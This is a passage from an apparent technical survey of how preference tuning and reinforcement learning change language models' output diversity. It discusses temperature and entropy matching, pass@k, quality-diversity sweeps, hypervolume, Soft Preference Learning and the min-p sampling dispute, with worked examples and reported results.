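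The gap grew with more training. In one run from Qwen2.5-7B, pass@1 on held-out competition problems rose from 10.2% for the base model to 25.1% after 150 training steps and 28.3% after 450. Over the same period, pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 68.3% and then to 63.9%.

All the main comparisons used $T = 0.6$ and top-p 0.95 for both models. Reinforcement learning usually lowers a model's entropy, so at the same temperature the trained model's 256 attempts may be more alike than the base model's. Its lower pass@256 might therefore result from the sampling settings, in which case a higher temperature would correct it.

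To test this, Yue and colleagues kept Qwen2.5-7B at $T = 0.6$, measured its output entropy on each benchmark, and raised the temperature of its trained version until the entropies roughly matched. The trained model came from SimpleRLZoo, a set of models trained with GRPO directly from base models, with a reward only for correct answers. On AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, raising the temperature from 0.6 to 0.9 increased the trained model's entropy from 0.22 to 0.47, close to the base model's. If these entropy figures are in nats, the increase is from 1.25 to 1.60 effective tokens, which gives about twelve times as many effective outputs over ten tokens.

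The higher temperature improved the trained model's pass@k slightly but left it below the base model's, presumably at larger values of $k$, since the trained models led on the first attempt in the main comparisons. Yue and colleagues conclude that lower entropy contributes to the narrowing but does not fully explain it.

The temperatures also give a rough estimate of how much training sharpened the model's distribution. If training had only rescaled the logits, it would have multiplied them by $0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5$ on AMC23, which is equivalent to an implicit temperature of about two thirds. But a gap in pass@k remained after matching entropy, so uniform rescaling can't fully explain the difference between these two models.

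The higher temperature is unlikely to have spoiled the trained model's answers. In a separate test, the trained model's performance stayed fairly stable across temperatures, while the base model's dropped above $T = 1$. Running the base model at $T = 0.6$ also helped, because the trained model could then match its entropy without going above $T = 1$. If the base model had run at $T = 1$, a ratio of 1.5 would have put the trained model at $T = 1.5$, where nonsense tokens are more likely.

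Lucky guesses could also explain the base model's coverage, since a model that produces more varied answers will sometimes reach the right number through faulty reasoning. In their main comparison, Yue and colleagues checked by hand the solutions to grade-school problems that each model solved less than 5% of the time. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. Guessing therefore can't account for much of the base model's coverage on those problems, although it could account for more on harder benchmarks with short numerical answers.

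The evidence is still limited. It comes from one pair of models, approximately matched at one entropy level per benchmark. AMC23 has only 40 problems, so solving one more raises the score by 2.5 points. The matched results appear only as curves, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap the higher temperature closed. Sampling at a single temperature may also understate what a model can solve, since *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that pooling samples from several temperatures let Qwen3-4B match a version trained by reinforcement learning.

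The matched entropy was also an average over all positions and problems, so the models can have the same average entropy even if they are random at quite different positions or on quite different problems.

### Equal entropy with the choices in different places

Suppose that a model solves each maths problem in two tokens. The first sets the method, algebra or geometry, and the second sets which of two phrasings the answer uses. The base model uses each method half the time and the first phrasing 90% of the time. The trained model uses algebra 99% of the time and the first phrasing 70% of the time. Of the problems, 80% can be solved only with algebra and the other 20% only with geometry.

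At $T = 1$ the base model has an average entropy of 0.51 nats per token and the trained model 0.33. Raising the trained model's temperature to about 2.2 makes the averages equal.

| Model | Algebra / geometry | First / second phrasing | Average entropy | pass@1 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, $T = 1$ | 50 / 50 | 90 / 10 | 0.51 | 50% | 99.6% |
| Trained, $T = 1$ | 99 / 1 | 70 / 30 | 0.33 | 79% | 82% |
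| Trained, $T = 2.2$ | 89 / 11 | 60 / 40 | 0.51 | 73% | 92% |

The entropies match exactly, but the trained model still does better than the base model with one attempt and worse with eight. Part of the added randomness affects only phrasing, which doesn't help solve problems. The trained model's choice of method is still much more lopsided than the base model's, and no finite temperature would make it even. Matching the entropy of whole outputs would give the same result, because each model's output consists of two independent choices with the same total entropy.

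Yue and colleagues found the same pattern, in which a higher temperature helps at large $k$ but doesn't restore the base model's coverage. The example doesn't prove that their models differ in this way, because a different ranking of tokens at the same entropy, as with the swapped colours earlier, could also leave a gap in coverage.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues provide more direct evidence that placement matters. They sampled their trained version of Qwen3-4B at three temperatures on 120 AIME problems. Its pass@256 was 58.3% at $T = 0.4$, 61.4% at 0.6 and 59.1% at 0.8, so raising the temperature above 0.6 didn't help. They also tested the hybrid described earlier, in which the base model writes most of the text and the trained model supplies its most likely token wherever the two models' top choices differ. The hybrid reached 67.5% at $T = 0.6$.

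The hybrid has no randomness where the models disagree and the base model's full randomness everywhere else. It solved more problems than the trained model did with a higher temperature at every position. However, Zhang, Lu and colleagues did not match the entropies, and they tried only three temperatures, all with top-p 0.95. Some of the hybrid's advantage could therefore come from having more randomness overall.

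### Token entropy and answer entropy

Most entropy matching uses token entropy because it is easy to compute. But Wu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on checkable answers can raise a model's token entropy while making its final answers more alike. They sampled every model at $T = 0.6$ and top-p 0.95, drawing 32 responses to each question on five maths benchmarks. The table gives averages over the benchmarks, with token and answer entropy in nats.

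| Trained model | Token entropy, before and after | Answer entropy, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B | 0.44 → 0.52 | 1.30 → 0.66 | 54.5% → 65.4% |
| DAPO-32B | 0.18 → 0.29 | 1.61 → 0.61 | 43.0% → 61.3% |
| AceReason-7B | 0.37 → 0.23 | 0.75 → 0.50 | 69.2% → 75.2% |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 0.37 → 0.16 | 0.75 → 0.54 | 69.2% → 74.7% |
| AceReason-14B | 0.33 → 0.14 | 0.54 → 0.38 | 75.4% → 79.6% |

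Answer entropy fell in all five models, but token entropy rose in two. DAPO-32B is the most relevant because it started from Qwen2.5-32B, a true base model. The other four started from models already trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Training raised DAPO-32B's average token entropy but reduced its effective number of answers per question from about 5 to 1.8. The model may have many more ways of reaching the same answer.

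For this pair, the direction of the temperature correction depends on which entropy is matched. Matching token entropy would mean lowering DAPO-32B's temperature, which would probably make its answers even more alike, whereas matching answer entropy would mean raising it. A researcher who looked only at token entropy might therefore conclude that the shared temperature had favoured the trained model in any comparison of diversity, while one who looked only at answers would conclude the opposite.

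The same problem arises between two trained models. Skywork-OR1-7B and AceReason-7B were trained from the same model, and Skywork has lower token entropy but higher answer entropy on all five benchmarks. *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) reports a similar mismatch between output entropy and pass@k. Its reinforcement learning method produced a model with lower output entropy than GRPO did, yet that model gained more from extra samples at the same temperature.

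Response length complicates the choice further. ProRL's average response shrank from 10,422 tokens to 6,479, while DAPO-32B's grew from 1,426 to 4,989. Multiplying average length by average token entropy roughly estimates the entropy of a whole response. For DAPO-32B, entropy rises both per token and per response. For ProRL, entropy per token rises, but entropy per response falls from about 4,600 nats to 3,400. A researcher matching ProRL to its starting point would therefore lower its temperature to equalise entropy per token, but raise it to equalise entropy per response.

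Answer entropy is closer to what users care about, but it is a poor target when questions have one right answer. A model that is always right has an answer entropy of zero. Matching it to a base model that spreads its samples over five answers would mean raising its temperature until it made enough mistakes, which would penalize it for being accurate. Wu and colleagues also count wrong and unfinished answers in the entropy, so part of the fall in the table comes from the rise in accuracy.

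The best quantity to match therefore depends on the question. Matching token entropy lets researchers test whether the models differ in how varied their outputs are in meaning or in which problems they can solve. If the question is whether alignment improves quality without reducing variety, it makes more sense to match the variety of the outputs, as Nadeem and colleagues did with Self-BLEU, and compare ratings. For stories, that could mean matching the number of distinct plots and asking readers which model's plots they prefer.

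### Matching a model to its training data

Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, used temperature to match a model to human text. This tests whether temperature can add the missing entropy without changing the text in other ways. The test includes no aligned model, so it can't show how alignment affects diversity.

They took short passages from OLMo's training data and had the model continue the same openings. Training data rarely contains several continuations of one opening, so they couldn't measure the entropy for each opening separately. Instead they used a conditional relative of the Vendi score. From the similarities between texts, they computed the entropy of all the pairs of openings and continuations and subtracted the entropy of the openings alone:

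$$H(Y \mid X) = H\!\left(\tfrac{1}{n} K_X \odot K_Y\right) - H\!\left(\tfrac{1}{n} K_X\right).$$

Here $K_X$ holds the similarities between openings, $K_Y$ holds those between continuations, $\odot$ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry, and $H$ is the entropy of a matrix's eigenvalues. The exponential of the result is an effective number of continuations. With 20,000 pairs, this number was 339 for the training data and 297 for OLMo sampled from its full distribution. Top-p 0.9 lowered OLMo's number to 287, and always taking the most likely token lowered it to 219.

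A simple word count gave the same order. The human continuations had 54 effective choices of country name, compared with 42 in OLMo's full-distribution samples and 27 when OLMo always took the most likely token.

Raising OLMo's temperature to about 1.9 brought its conditional entropy roughly up to that of the data. At that temperature, Wu and Farnia measured a precision of 0.930, compared with 1.000 for the data. Precision is the share of the output that falls within the estimated range of the training continuations. OLMo's text was also harder for a separate language model to predict, with an average negative log-likelihood of 4.938 compared with 4.679 for the data. Some of the added entropy evidently came from continuations that people would be unlikely to write.

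As an alternative to raising the temperature, they generated ten continuations for each opening and gave more weight to the underrepresented ones. This scored 0.979 on precision and 3.713 on negative log-likelihood, and they regard both as improvements over temperature. The precision score supports them, but the negative log-likelihood is less convincing because the aim was to resemble the human-written data, which scored 4.679. The reweighted text was more predictable than the data, and the higher-temperature text, at 4.938, was less predictable but closer.

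The temperature of 1.9 also depends on the kind of entropy being matched. In the calibration study by Cao and colleagues, base models had too much token entropy at $T = 1$, so by that measure they have to run below $T = 1$, rather than at 1.9, to match human text. That study also used different models and far longer continuations than the two to four tokens of the main OLMo experiments.

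## Comparisons of whole quality-diversity curves

In a temperature sweep, each temperature gives one point on a graph of quality against diversity, and the points for one model form a curve. If alignment training had only multiplied the logits by a constant, the base and aligned models' curves would coincide, because a difference in implicit temperature changes where $T = 1$ falls on the curve without moving the curve itself.

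A temperature sweep therefore removes implicit temperature from the comparison without anyone having to measure it. But it takes many more samples than a comparison at one temperature, and it needs a measure of quality, which a comparison of diversity alone doesn't need.

### Text GANs and the origin of the sweep

Caccia and colleagues proposed the temperature sweep to test several teams' reports that generative adversarial networks (GANs) wrote better text than ordinary language models. In a GAN, the generator is trained to produce text that a second network classifies as real, while the second network is trained to tell generated text from real text.

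One standard test used artificial data generated by a small neural network with random weights, called the oracle. The oracle gives every sequence a probability, so the average negative log-likelihood of a model's samples under the oracle measures their quality exactly, with lower values meaning better samples.

| Model | Oracle loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary language model, $T = 1$ | 9.40 |
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
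| RankGAN | 8.25 |
| LeakGAN | 7.04 |
| Ordinary language model, $T = 0.4$ | 5.50 |
| Ordinary language model, $T = 0.001$ | 4.58 |

At $T = 1$ the ordinary model has a worse oracle loss than all three GANs, but at $T = 0.4$ it beats them easily. It gets its best score at $T = 0.001$, where it writes the same sequence again and again. Oracle loss measures only quality, so any model can improve its score by becoming less random. The GANs probably gained part of their advantage this way, since Caccia and colleagues saw a generator's entropy drop sharply as soon as adversarial training began.

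They then measured diversity as well, across a range of temperatures. The ordinary model did better than the GANs at every level of diversity, on both the artificial data and news text. Only cooperative training, a related method, matched it, and only on the artificial data.

Another experiment compared 30 GANs that differed only in the temperature used during training. The models adapted to that temperature, so those trained at higher temperatures produced less varied text when sampled afterwards. A model's implicit temperature can thus depend on a training setting unrelated to what the model was meant to learn.

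### Dominating and crossing curves

The results on news text show why single points are hard to compare. BLEU measures quality as the overlap of the generated sentences with real news, and Self-BLEU measures diversity.

| Model | BLEU (higher is better) | Self-BLEU (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary language model, $T = 0.8$ | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| LeakGAN | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| SeqGAN | 0.09 | 0.27 |

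The ordinary model beats LeakGAN on both quality and diversity. SeqGAN's text is more varied than the ordinary model's but much worse, so neither model beats the other on both measures. To settle that comparison, we need to know how good the ordinary model's text is at a temperature that makes it as varied as SeqGAN's.

One model's curve dominates another's if it has higher quality at every level of diversity. A user who can set the temperature then has no reason to choose the other model. If the curves cross, neither model is better overall, because one is better for users who want the best single text and the other for users who want variety.

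If the aligned model's curve dominates the base model's, the loss of diversity measured at a shared temperature would be due to the temperature setting. A user could raise the aligned model's temperature and get the base model's variety at equal or better quality. If the curves cross and the base model is ahead at the diverse end, the base model offers variety that the aligned model can't supply at the same quality at any temperature.

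### Hypervolume

Researchers often reduce a curve to a single number, the hypervolume. They choose a reference point with low quality and low diversity and draw a rectangle from it to each point on the curve. The hypervolume is the total area the rectangles cover, counting overlaps once. Points that fall below the reference on either axis contribute nothing.

Suppose model A's (diversity, quality) scores are (0.2, 0.9) at a low temperature and (0.5, 0.7) at a higher one, while model B's are (0.4, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.4). With the reference point at zero on both axes, A's rectangles have areas of 0.18 and 0.35 and overlap by 0.14, so its hypervolume is 0.39. B's is 0.48. If the researcher decides that text with a quality below 0.6 is useless and raises the reference quality to 0.6, B's second point no longer counts, and A has the larger hypervolume, at 0.09 compared with 0.08 for B.

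When two models' quality-diversity curves cross, hypervolume always gives one model a higher score, but changing the reference point can change which one, even though the curves stay the same.

### LLaMA 2 and Qwen 2.5 from T = 0 to T = 2

Sumita and colleagues tested base and aligned models with about seven billion parameters at temperatures from $T = 0$ to $T = 2$ in steps of 0.2, without top-p. The models translated Japanese texts into English and summarised news articles, with ten outputs for each of 500 inputs. Quality was measured with COMET for translation and BERTScore for summaries, which both use neural networks to compare an output with a human-written reference. Quality stayed fairly stable up to $T = 1$ and then fell sharply.

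The table gives hypervolumes in thousandths. Lexical diversity is one minus Self-BLEU, and semantic diversity is embedding distance.

| Model family | Task | Lexical, base | Lexical, aligned | Semantic, base | Semantic, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 | Translation | 11.89 | 15.98 | 7.12 | 7.71 |
| LLaMA 2 | Summaries | 2.16 | 9.64 | 2.83 | 3.34 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Translation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 11.99 | 0.00 |
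| Qwen 2.5 | Summaries | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.00 |

When both models can use any temperature, the aligned LLaMA 2 model leads in all four comparisons, so the usual claim of a loss after alignment doesn't hold on these tasks. For Qwen 2.5, the base model leads on semantic diversity.

Sumita and colleagues did not test whether the differences between base and aligned models were significant. They compared each original model with merged models, which take their lower layers from the aligned model and their upper layers from the base model. The confidence intervals from those tests give a rough guide. On semantic diversity in translation, the interval for the merged LLaMA 2 models' lead was 9.5 to 11.5 over the base model and 9.0 to 10.8 over the aligned one. These intervals overlap so much that the aligned model's lead of 0.59 over the base model could easily be due to chance. Its leads on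 lexical diversity look less likely to be.

The zeros for Qwen 2.5 come from the choice of reference point. Sumita and colleagues used the lower of the two models' qualities and the lower of their diversities, both at $T = 1$. The aligned Qwen model had lower quality than its base model on both tasks. If it was also less diverse in meaning, its own point at $T = 1$ was the reference. A higher temperature would raise its diversity but push its quality below the reference, and a lower temperature would do the opposite. Its hypervolume would then be zero however much variety it gained at $T = 1.2$. The base model's 11.99 shows that it did better than the aligned model at $T = 1$, but the zero is almost no evidence about the rest of the aligned model's curve.

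Both Qwen models score zero on lexical diversity because no temperature in the sweep put either model above the reference on both axes. A sweep with smaller temperature steps might have included one that did.

The aligned Qwen model's poor quality is probably due to the prompt format. Sumita and colleagues gave every model plain text without a chat template, which suits base models. Leaving out the template also tends to make aligned models more diverse, as the earlier comparison of prompt formats showed, so the LLaMA 2 result may overstate the aligned model's diversity in normal use.

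Both tasks have a fairly narrow range of right answers. The team also generated stories and dialogue, but did not measure their quality, because a good story can differ from the reference story. The sweep therefore leaves out the kind of writing where people most want variety.

### Sweeps on open-ended requests

*Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared Llama-3-8B with its aligned version on requests that have no single right answer. With both models at $T = 1$ and top-p 0.9, ten outputs from the base model formed 8.13 clusters of meaning on average, and ten from the aligned model formed 2.58. A reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer, gave the base model's outputs an average score of 1.28 and the aligned model's 7.62. Wang and colleagues summarise this as 3.15 times the diversity for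 the base model and 5.95 times the quality for the aligned model.

The second ratio has little meaning because a reward scale has no natural zero. Adding ten to every score would leave all the preferences unchanged but shrink the ratio to about 1.6. More importantly, the comparison has only one point for each model, like the one between SeqGAN and the ordinary language model. The two points show that the base model is more diverse and the aligned model is better, but not what the aligned model could do at a higher temperature.

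In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues swept the temperature of both models, using eleven measures of diversity and two of quality. For each of the 22 pairs of measures, they computed Coverage, a metric related to hypervolume. Coverage is the area under a model's quality-diversity curve inside a rectangle, divided by the rectangle's area. The rectangle spans quality from the base model's level at $T = 1$ to the aligned model's level at $T = 1$, and diversity from the aligned model's level at $T = 1$ to the highest possible value.

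| Test set | Lexical, base | Lexical, aligned | Semantic, base | Semantic, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoveltyBench (short open-ended requests) | 0.142 | 0.273 | 0.142 | 0.128 |
| WildChat (real user requests) | 0.000 | 0.253 | 0.000 | 0.077 |
| Narrative-Discourse (long stories) | 0.151 | 0.282 | 0.153 | 0.106 |

A higher temperature restores much more variety of wording than of content. The aligned model has the better lexical score on all three test sets, but the base model is ahead on semantic diversity on two of them. This fits the results for Olmo 3, whose final Think model worded a small range of stories in many ways. In Sumita and colleagues' sweep, the aligned LLaMA 2 model led clearly on wording but only slightly on meaning.

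Some of the aligned model's lexical score is spurious. Wang and colleagues note that at high temperatures it wrote long, poor texts whose unusual words inflated the diversity measures. Such texts still count if their quality is above the base model's at $T = 1$, which is a low threshold because the base model's average reward is 1.28, against 7.62 for the aligned model.

The base model's scores are harder to interpret. Its lexical and semantic Coverage on NoveltyBench agree to three decimal places, which would be unlikely if they depended much on the eleven diversity measures. Wang and colleagues discard every point outside the rectangle, and perhaps few of the base model's points remained. Its Coverage of zero on WildChat can't mean that its outputs lacked variety, since it produced three times as many clusters as the aligned model at $T = 1$ on a sample of those requests.

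*Intent Factored Generation* (2025) reports a simpler temperature sweep, in which Qwen models wrote reader comments on news articles. The researchers measured diversity as the entropy over groups of comments that another language model judged to be similar in meaning. The instruction-tuned model's entropy was significantly lower than the base model's. The researchers also read the comments and marked the temperature at which each model's output became incoherent or irrelevant, but they did not plot quality.

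A lower implicit temperature alone could explain the tuned model's lower entropy, so a better comparison is how much entropy each model reaches by the point where its text breaks down. Marking that point by hand allows only a coarse comparison, because text can get much worse before a reader calls it incoherent.

### Why a higher temperature may not restore coverage

In the simplified case that Verine and colleagues worked out, coverage rises with temperature and then falls because the model makes different errors at two positions in the text. A higher temperature corrects the error at one position, where the model gives some acceptable tokens too little probability, but worsens the error at the other, where it gives some probability to unacceptable tokens.

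For example, suppose ten tokens are acceptable at the first position, but the model gives five of them a probability of 0.18 each and the other five 0.02 each. At the second position, ten acceptable tokens share 99% of the probability equally, and 100,000 unacceptable ones share the remaining 1%.

| Temperature | Neglected token at first position | Acceptable token at second position | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
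| 1 | 10% | 99% | 9.9% |
| 1.2 | 14% | 91% | 12.5% |
| 1.5 | 19% | 50% | 9.4% |
| 2 | 25% | 9% | 2.3% |

The last column is the chance of getting an acceptable text that begins with one of the neglected tokens. It rises by about a quarter at $T = 1.2$, is back below its starting value at $T = 1.5$, and is almost zero at $T = 2$. Variety at the first position keeps improving as the temperature rises, but the second kind of error has hundreds of chances to occur in a long text, so the peak comes at a lower temperature.

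A higher temperature does more damage when fewer tokens are acceptable. Verine and colleagues estimated how many are acceptable by counting the tokens a strong language model needs to reach 90% of the probability. This took 0.03% of the vocabulary on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, and 3.86% on story prompts. By this reasoning, a higher temperature should harm programs more than stories.

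They also varied the sampling temperature of Llama 3.1 models from $T = 0.2$ to $T = 2$ on CodeContests. All the models had undergone instruction tuning or reinforcement learning on the results of running their code. They measured quality by pass@1 and coverage by pass@100 minus pass@1. Lowering the temperature usually improved quality and always reduced coverage. Raising it added little or no coverage before coverage began to fall.

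The study didn't sweep the corresponding base models, so it can't show that alignment caused the problem. If the aligned model were just a sharper copy of its base model, its coverage would reach the same peak at a higher temperature. An aligned model's peak coverage is lower than its base model's only if training lowered the probabilities of acceptable tokens more than those of tail tokens.

Training can also improve the curve. Verine and colleagues fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Olmo model to write short Python programs, once with the ordinary loss and once with a loss that gives more weight to tokens the model finds unlikely. The ordinary model's coverage peaked at 0.47 at $T = 1.6$, where its quality was 0.20. The other model did better on both measures at $T = 1$, with coverage of 0.50 and quality of 0.21.

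### Controlling entropy during training

Preference tuning offers a similar choice. Slocum and colleagues start from the KL penalty in the RLHF objective, which does two jobs at once. It rewards entropy in the new model, and it rewards text that is likely under the reference model. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives the two jobs separate weights:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] + \alpha H(\pi) - \beta H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

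Here $H(\pi)$ is the entropy of the new model's outputs, and $H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the cross-entropy, the average of $-\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ over those outputs. Setting $\alpha = \beta$ gives back the usual objective. In general the best distribution is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\beta/\alpha} \exp\left(r(x,y)/\alpha\right) \propto \pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x)^{\beta/\alpha},$$

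where $\pi_{\text{DPO}}$ is the best distribution under the usual objective, which DPO shares. The ratio $\alpha/\beta$ thus acts as a sequence-level temperature on the DPO model, set during training.

Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct, an already aligned model, with both DPO and Soft Preference Learning. They swept the DPO model's token-level temperature from 1 to 1.5 and Soft Preference Learning's ratio $\alpha/\beta$ from 1 to 11. They compared the resulting curves using every pairing of three quality measures with three diversity measures, and Soft Preference Learning dominated the temperature sweep in all nine comparisons. At $T = 1.4$, one of the DPO model's two-sentence stories about a doctor turned into stray names and pieces of program code. The models trained with more entropy eventually lost quality too, but their outputs never became mostly nonsense.

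Soft Preference Learning's advantage extended to problems with a checkable answer. On the hardest grade-school maths problems, with 128 attempts each, it solved 10 percentage points more than DPO at $T = 1$ and 4 points more than DPO at a higher temperature. Plain DPO did best on easy and medium problems.

As the earlier example of two openings showed, token-level temperature can't reverse a sharpening of whole texts, so the aligned model's curve could lie below the base model's even if no text had moved up or down in the ranking. Soft Preference Learning produces the flatter distribution directly, at least in theory, and the experiments suggest that it reaches combinations of quality and diversity that token-level temperature can't. A gap between the curves is therefore evidence that a higher temperature doesn't restore the lost variety, but not proof that training erased it.

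### Ways to get beyond both curves

Other methods reach similar combinations of quality and diversity without any training. Sumita and colleagues' merged models, all sampled at $T = 1$, had larger hypervolumes than temperature sampling from either original model in most comparisons. For lexical diversity in LLaMA 2 translation, the hypervolume was 43.80 for the merged models, 11.89 for the base model and 15.98 for the aligned one. The comparison favours merging somewhat, because it used 31 merged models but only 11 temperatures, and more points fill more of the area. But for almost every merged LLaMA 2 model, neither original did at least as well on both quality and lexical diversity at any temperature tested.

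Wang and colleagues instead combined the two models by switching between them during generation. In the version that did best, the aligned model handles punctuation and formatting, and the base model writes wherever its most likely token has a probability below a threshold. Raising the threshold gives more of the text to the base model. Averaged over the three test sets, the best versions had a Coverage of 0.403, compared with 0.186 for the aligned model across its range of temperatures.

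Replacing the base model with a second aligned model reduced Coverage on NoveltyBench from 0.474 to 0.014, so the extra variety comes from the base model rather than from switching between models. The rule for switching had less effect on Coverage, which was still 0.451 when the choice between the base and aligned models was random. But random switching mostly varied the wording, and it produced none of the best available combinations of quality and semantic entropy.

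*Intent Factored Generation* gets more variety from a single model by sampling in two steps. The model first writes a short summary or a few keywords for its answer at a high temperature, then writes the answer at a lower one. On 182 recent programming problems, a 32-billion-parameter coding model solved 48 within ten attempts when sampled normally and 55 with this method. It solved 52 when it wrote the summaries but used the same temperature for both steps. On the first attempt, the full method solved slightly fewer problems than normal sampling, 30 compared with 34.

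The coding model's weights were the same in every case, so the curve from an ordinary sweep describes a model together with one way of adding randomness. If a base model's curve is higher than an aligned model's, a better sampler might close the gap. It might also raise the base model's curve, so a fair test would use that sampler on both models.

### The choice of quality measure

A sweep is only as reliable as its measure of quality, especially at high temperatures, where the texts least resemble those the measure was designed for. When Caccia and colleagues adjusted an ordinary model's temperature until its BLEU score equalled that of real news text, the sentences were often ungrammatical and made little sense. To get consistently good sentences, they had to lower the temperature until BLEU was twice as high as for real text, so human writing would count as low in quality by this measure.

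Newer measures have similar problems. Wang and colleagues asked four expert annotators to compare their switching method with the aligned model at settings where the reward model scored the two almost equally, at 5.85 and 5.93. On NoveltyBench, the annotators rated the switching method's quality at 4.04 out of 5 on average and the aligned model's at 2.83. Two points with the same automatic quality score can therefore differ widely in quality as judged by people. If a reward model overrates an aligned model's high-temperature text, a temperature sweep will make raising the temperature look like a better remedy than it is.

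Using a chatbot as the judge doesn't solve the problem. *Intent Factored Generation* had GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 choose the better of two responses, but dropped the test because neither judge chose reliably when one or both responses were gibberish. The paper attributes this to the judges being unfamiliar with such text.

Measuring diversity can also introduce errors. In the same team's preference-tuning experiment, a model grouped responses by meaning, and its instructions included an example that counted a string of random words as different from a sensible answer. Under that rule, each incoherent response tends to form its own group and raise the entropy. The reward model's score for that response then has to be low enough to offset the apparent gain in diversity.

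### Temperature ranges and curves that don't overlap

The same range of temperatures covers different parts of the two models' curves. In the earlier colour example, training tripled every logit, so the aligned model at $T = 2$ behaves like the base model at $T = 0.67$. Sweeping both models from 0 to 2 would therefore give the aligned model a smaller hypervolume than the base model, even though their full curves are identical.

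Caccia and colleagues stopped lowering the temperature when a second language model could learn no more from the generated text than from word frequencies alone. They saw no value in sampling the ordinary model above $T = 1$, because training on human text doesn't make a model less varied than its data. That reasoning holds for a base model but not for an aligned one, which has to be sampled above $T = 1$ to test whether a higher temperature can restore the lost variety.

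Slocum and colleagues stopped at $T = 1.5$ because nearly all responses beyond it were nonsense. But the temperature at which a model breaks down depends partly on the truncation rule. They also swept the DPO model with top-k, top-p and min-p, which drops tokens that are far less likely than the most likely one. Soft Preference Learning had beaten plain temperature sampling on all nine pairs of measures, but it beat all of these samplers on only six.

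Sometimes the two curves share no level of quality. A base model may follow a request so poorly that its best text, at any temperature, is worse than the aligned model's text just before it breaks down. The curves then can't be used to compare the models' diversity at equal quality, and any single score for them depends mainly on the reference point. The base model's zero on WildChat may be an example.

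A few worked examples in the prompt can help by showing a base model what sort of answer to give. *Intent Factored Generation* used such examples in its comparison of base and instruction-tuned models. The examples raise the base model's quality and bring the curves closer together, but they may also narrow the range of what it writes, so the comparison may not quite measure the variety the base model has without them.

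## Comparisons with settings tuned for each model

In a tuned-per-model comparison, each model runs at its own temperature and top-p, and the researcher compares one point per model instead of the whole curves of a temperature sweep. The result depends on the goal of the tuning:

- The developers' recommended settings show how much variety a user gets from each model by following the documentation.
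- Settings that maximise a target, such as accuracy or pass@k, show how well each model can do on that particular task.
- The most diverse setting above a quality floor shows how much variety each model can offer before its outputs become too poor to use.

Suppose a prompt has four acceptable answers, A to D, and ten unacceptable ones. At $T = 1$ a base model gives the acceptable answers probabilities of 0.40, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.15, and each unacceptable answer 0.01. The aligned model gives the acceptable answers 0.90, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.02, and each unacceptable one 0.001. In the table, "effective answers" counts only the acceptable ones.

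| Goal of the tuning | $T$, base | $T$, aligned | Acceptable, base | Acceptable, aligned | Effective answers, base | Effective answers, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' advice, if it is $T = 1$ for both | 1 | 1 | 90% | 99% | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| Largest share of acceptable answers | near 0 | near 0 | 100% | 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Best chance of answer D in ten attempts | 1.15 | 3.5 | 86% | 60% | 3.7 | 3.5 |
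| Most variety with at least 90% acceptable | 1 | 1.6 | 90% | 90% | 3.6 | 2.3 |

Tuning for quality alone removes the loss of diversity, because both models then always answer A. Tuning for the chance of D nearly closes the gap, but at a temperature where 40% of the aligned model's answers are unacceptable, since this criterion doesn't penalize a bad attempt as long as another one succeeds. The base model still finds D more often, in 81% of sets of ten compared with 63%. When at least 90% of answers must be acceptable, the aligned model recovers some variety but not all.

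Real base models are also more accurate at low temperatures. In tests by Yang and colleagues, the base model Llama-3-70B was far more accurate at $T = 0.6$ than at $T = 1$. A researcher tuning for accuracy would choose 0.6, where the base and aligned models had almost the same branching factor. The comparison would then miss the base model's extra variety at higher temperatures.

### How much tuning each side gets

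Picking the best of several settings favours whichever model has more settings to pick from. If all settings are equally good and each measured score has a random error of one point, the best of two scores will be 0.56 points too high on average, and the best of twenty 1.87 points too high. A model tested at twenty settings would therefore lead an equally good model tested at two by an average of 1.3 points.

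This problem is central to a dispute over the truncation rule min-p. Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, proposed it as a replacement for top-p. Their rule keeps a token $v$ if

$$P(v) \ge p_{\text{base}} \times \max_w P(w),$$

usually with $p_{\text{base}}$ between 0.05 and 0.1. They reported better quality and more diversity than with top-p, especially at high temperatures. The dispute concerns sampling rules on a single model, but the same problem of fairness arises between a base model and an aligned one.

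The table gives their accuracy figures for Mistral 7B on GSM8K.

| Sampling rule | $T = 0.7$ | $T = 1$ | $T = 1.5$ | $T = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | 29.6% | 17.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Top-p | 36.1% | 27.7% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Min-p | 35.2% | 30.9% | 18.4% | 6.2% |

At a shared temperature of 1.5, min-p leads top-p by almost 18 points. When each rule runs at its best temperature in the table, top-p leads by 0.9 points, which is within the margin of error. Min-p is clearly the better choice for someone who has to sample at $T = 1.5$, but if only correct answers matter, a lower temperature is better and either rule works.

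Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, re-examined the evidence and found that, in one set of tests where a language model judged creative writing, min-p had received about twice as much tuning as top-p and ten times as much as plain temperature sampling. Nguyen and colleagues had also reported the higher of two win rates for min-p (52.01% rather than 50.14%) and the lower of two for top-p (50.07% rather than 50.43%). The revised version of their paper gives the higher figure for top-p.

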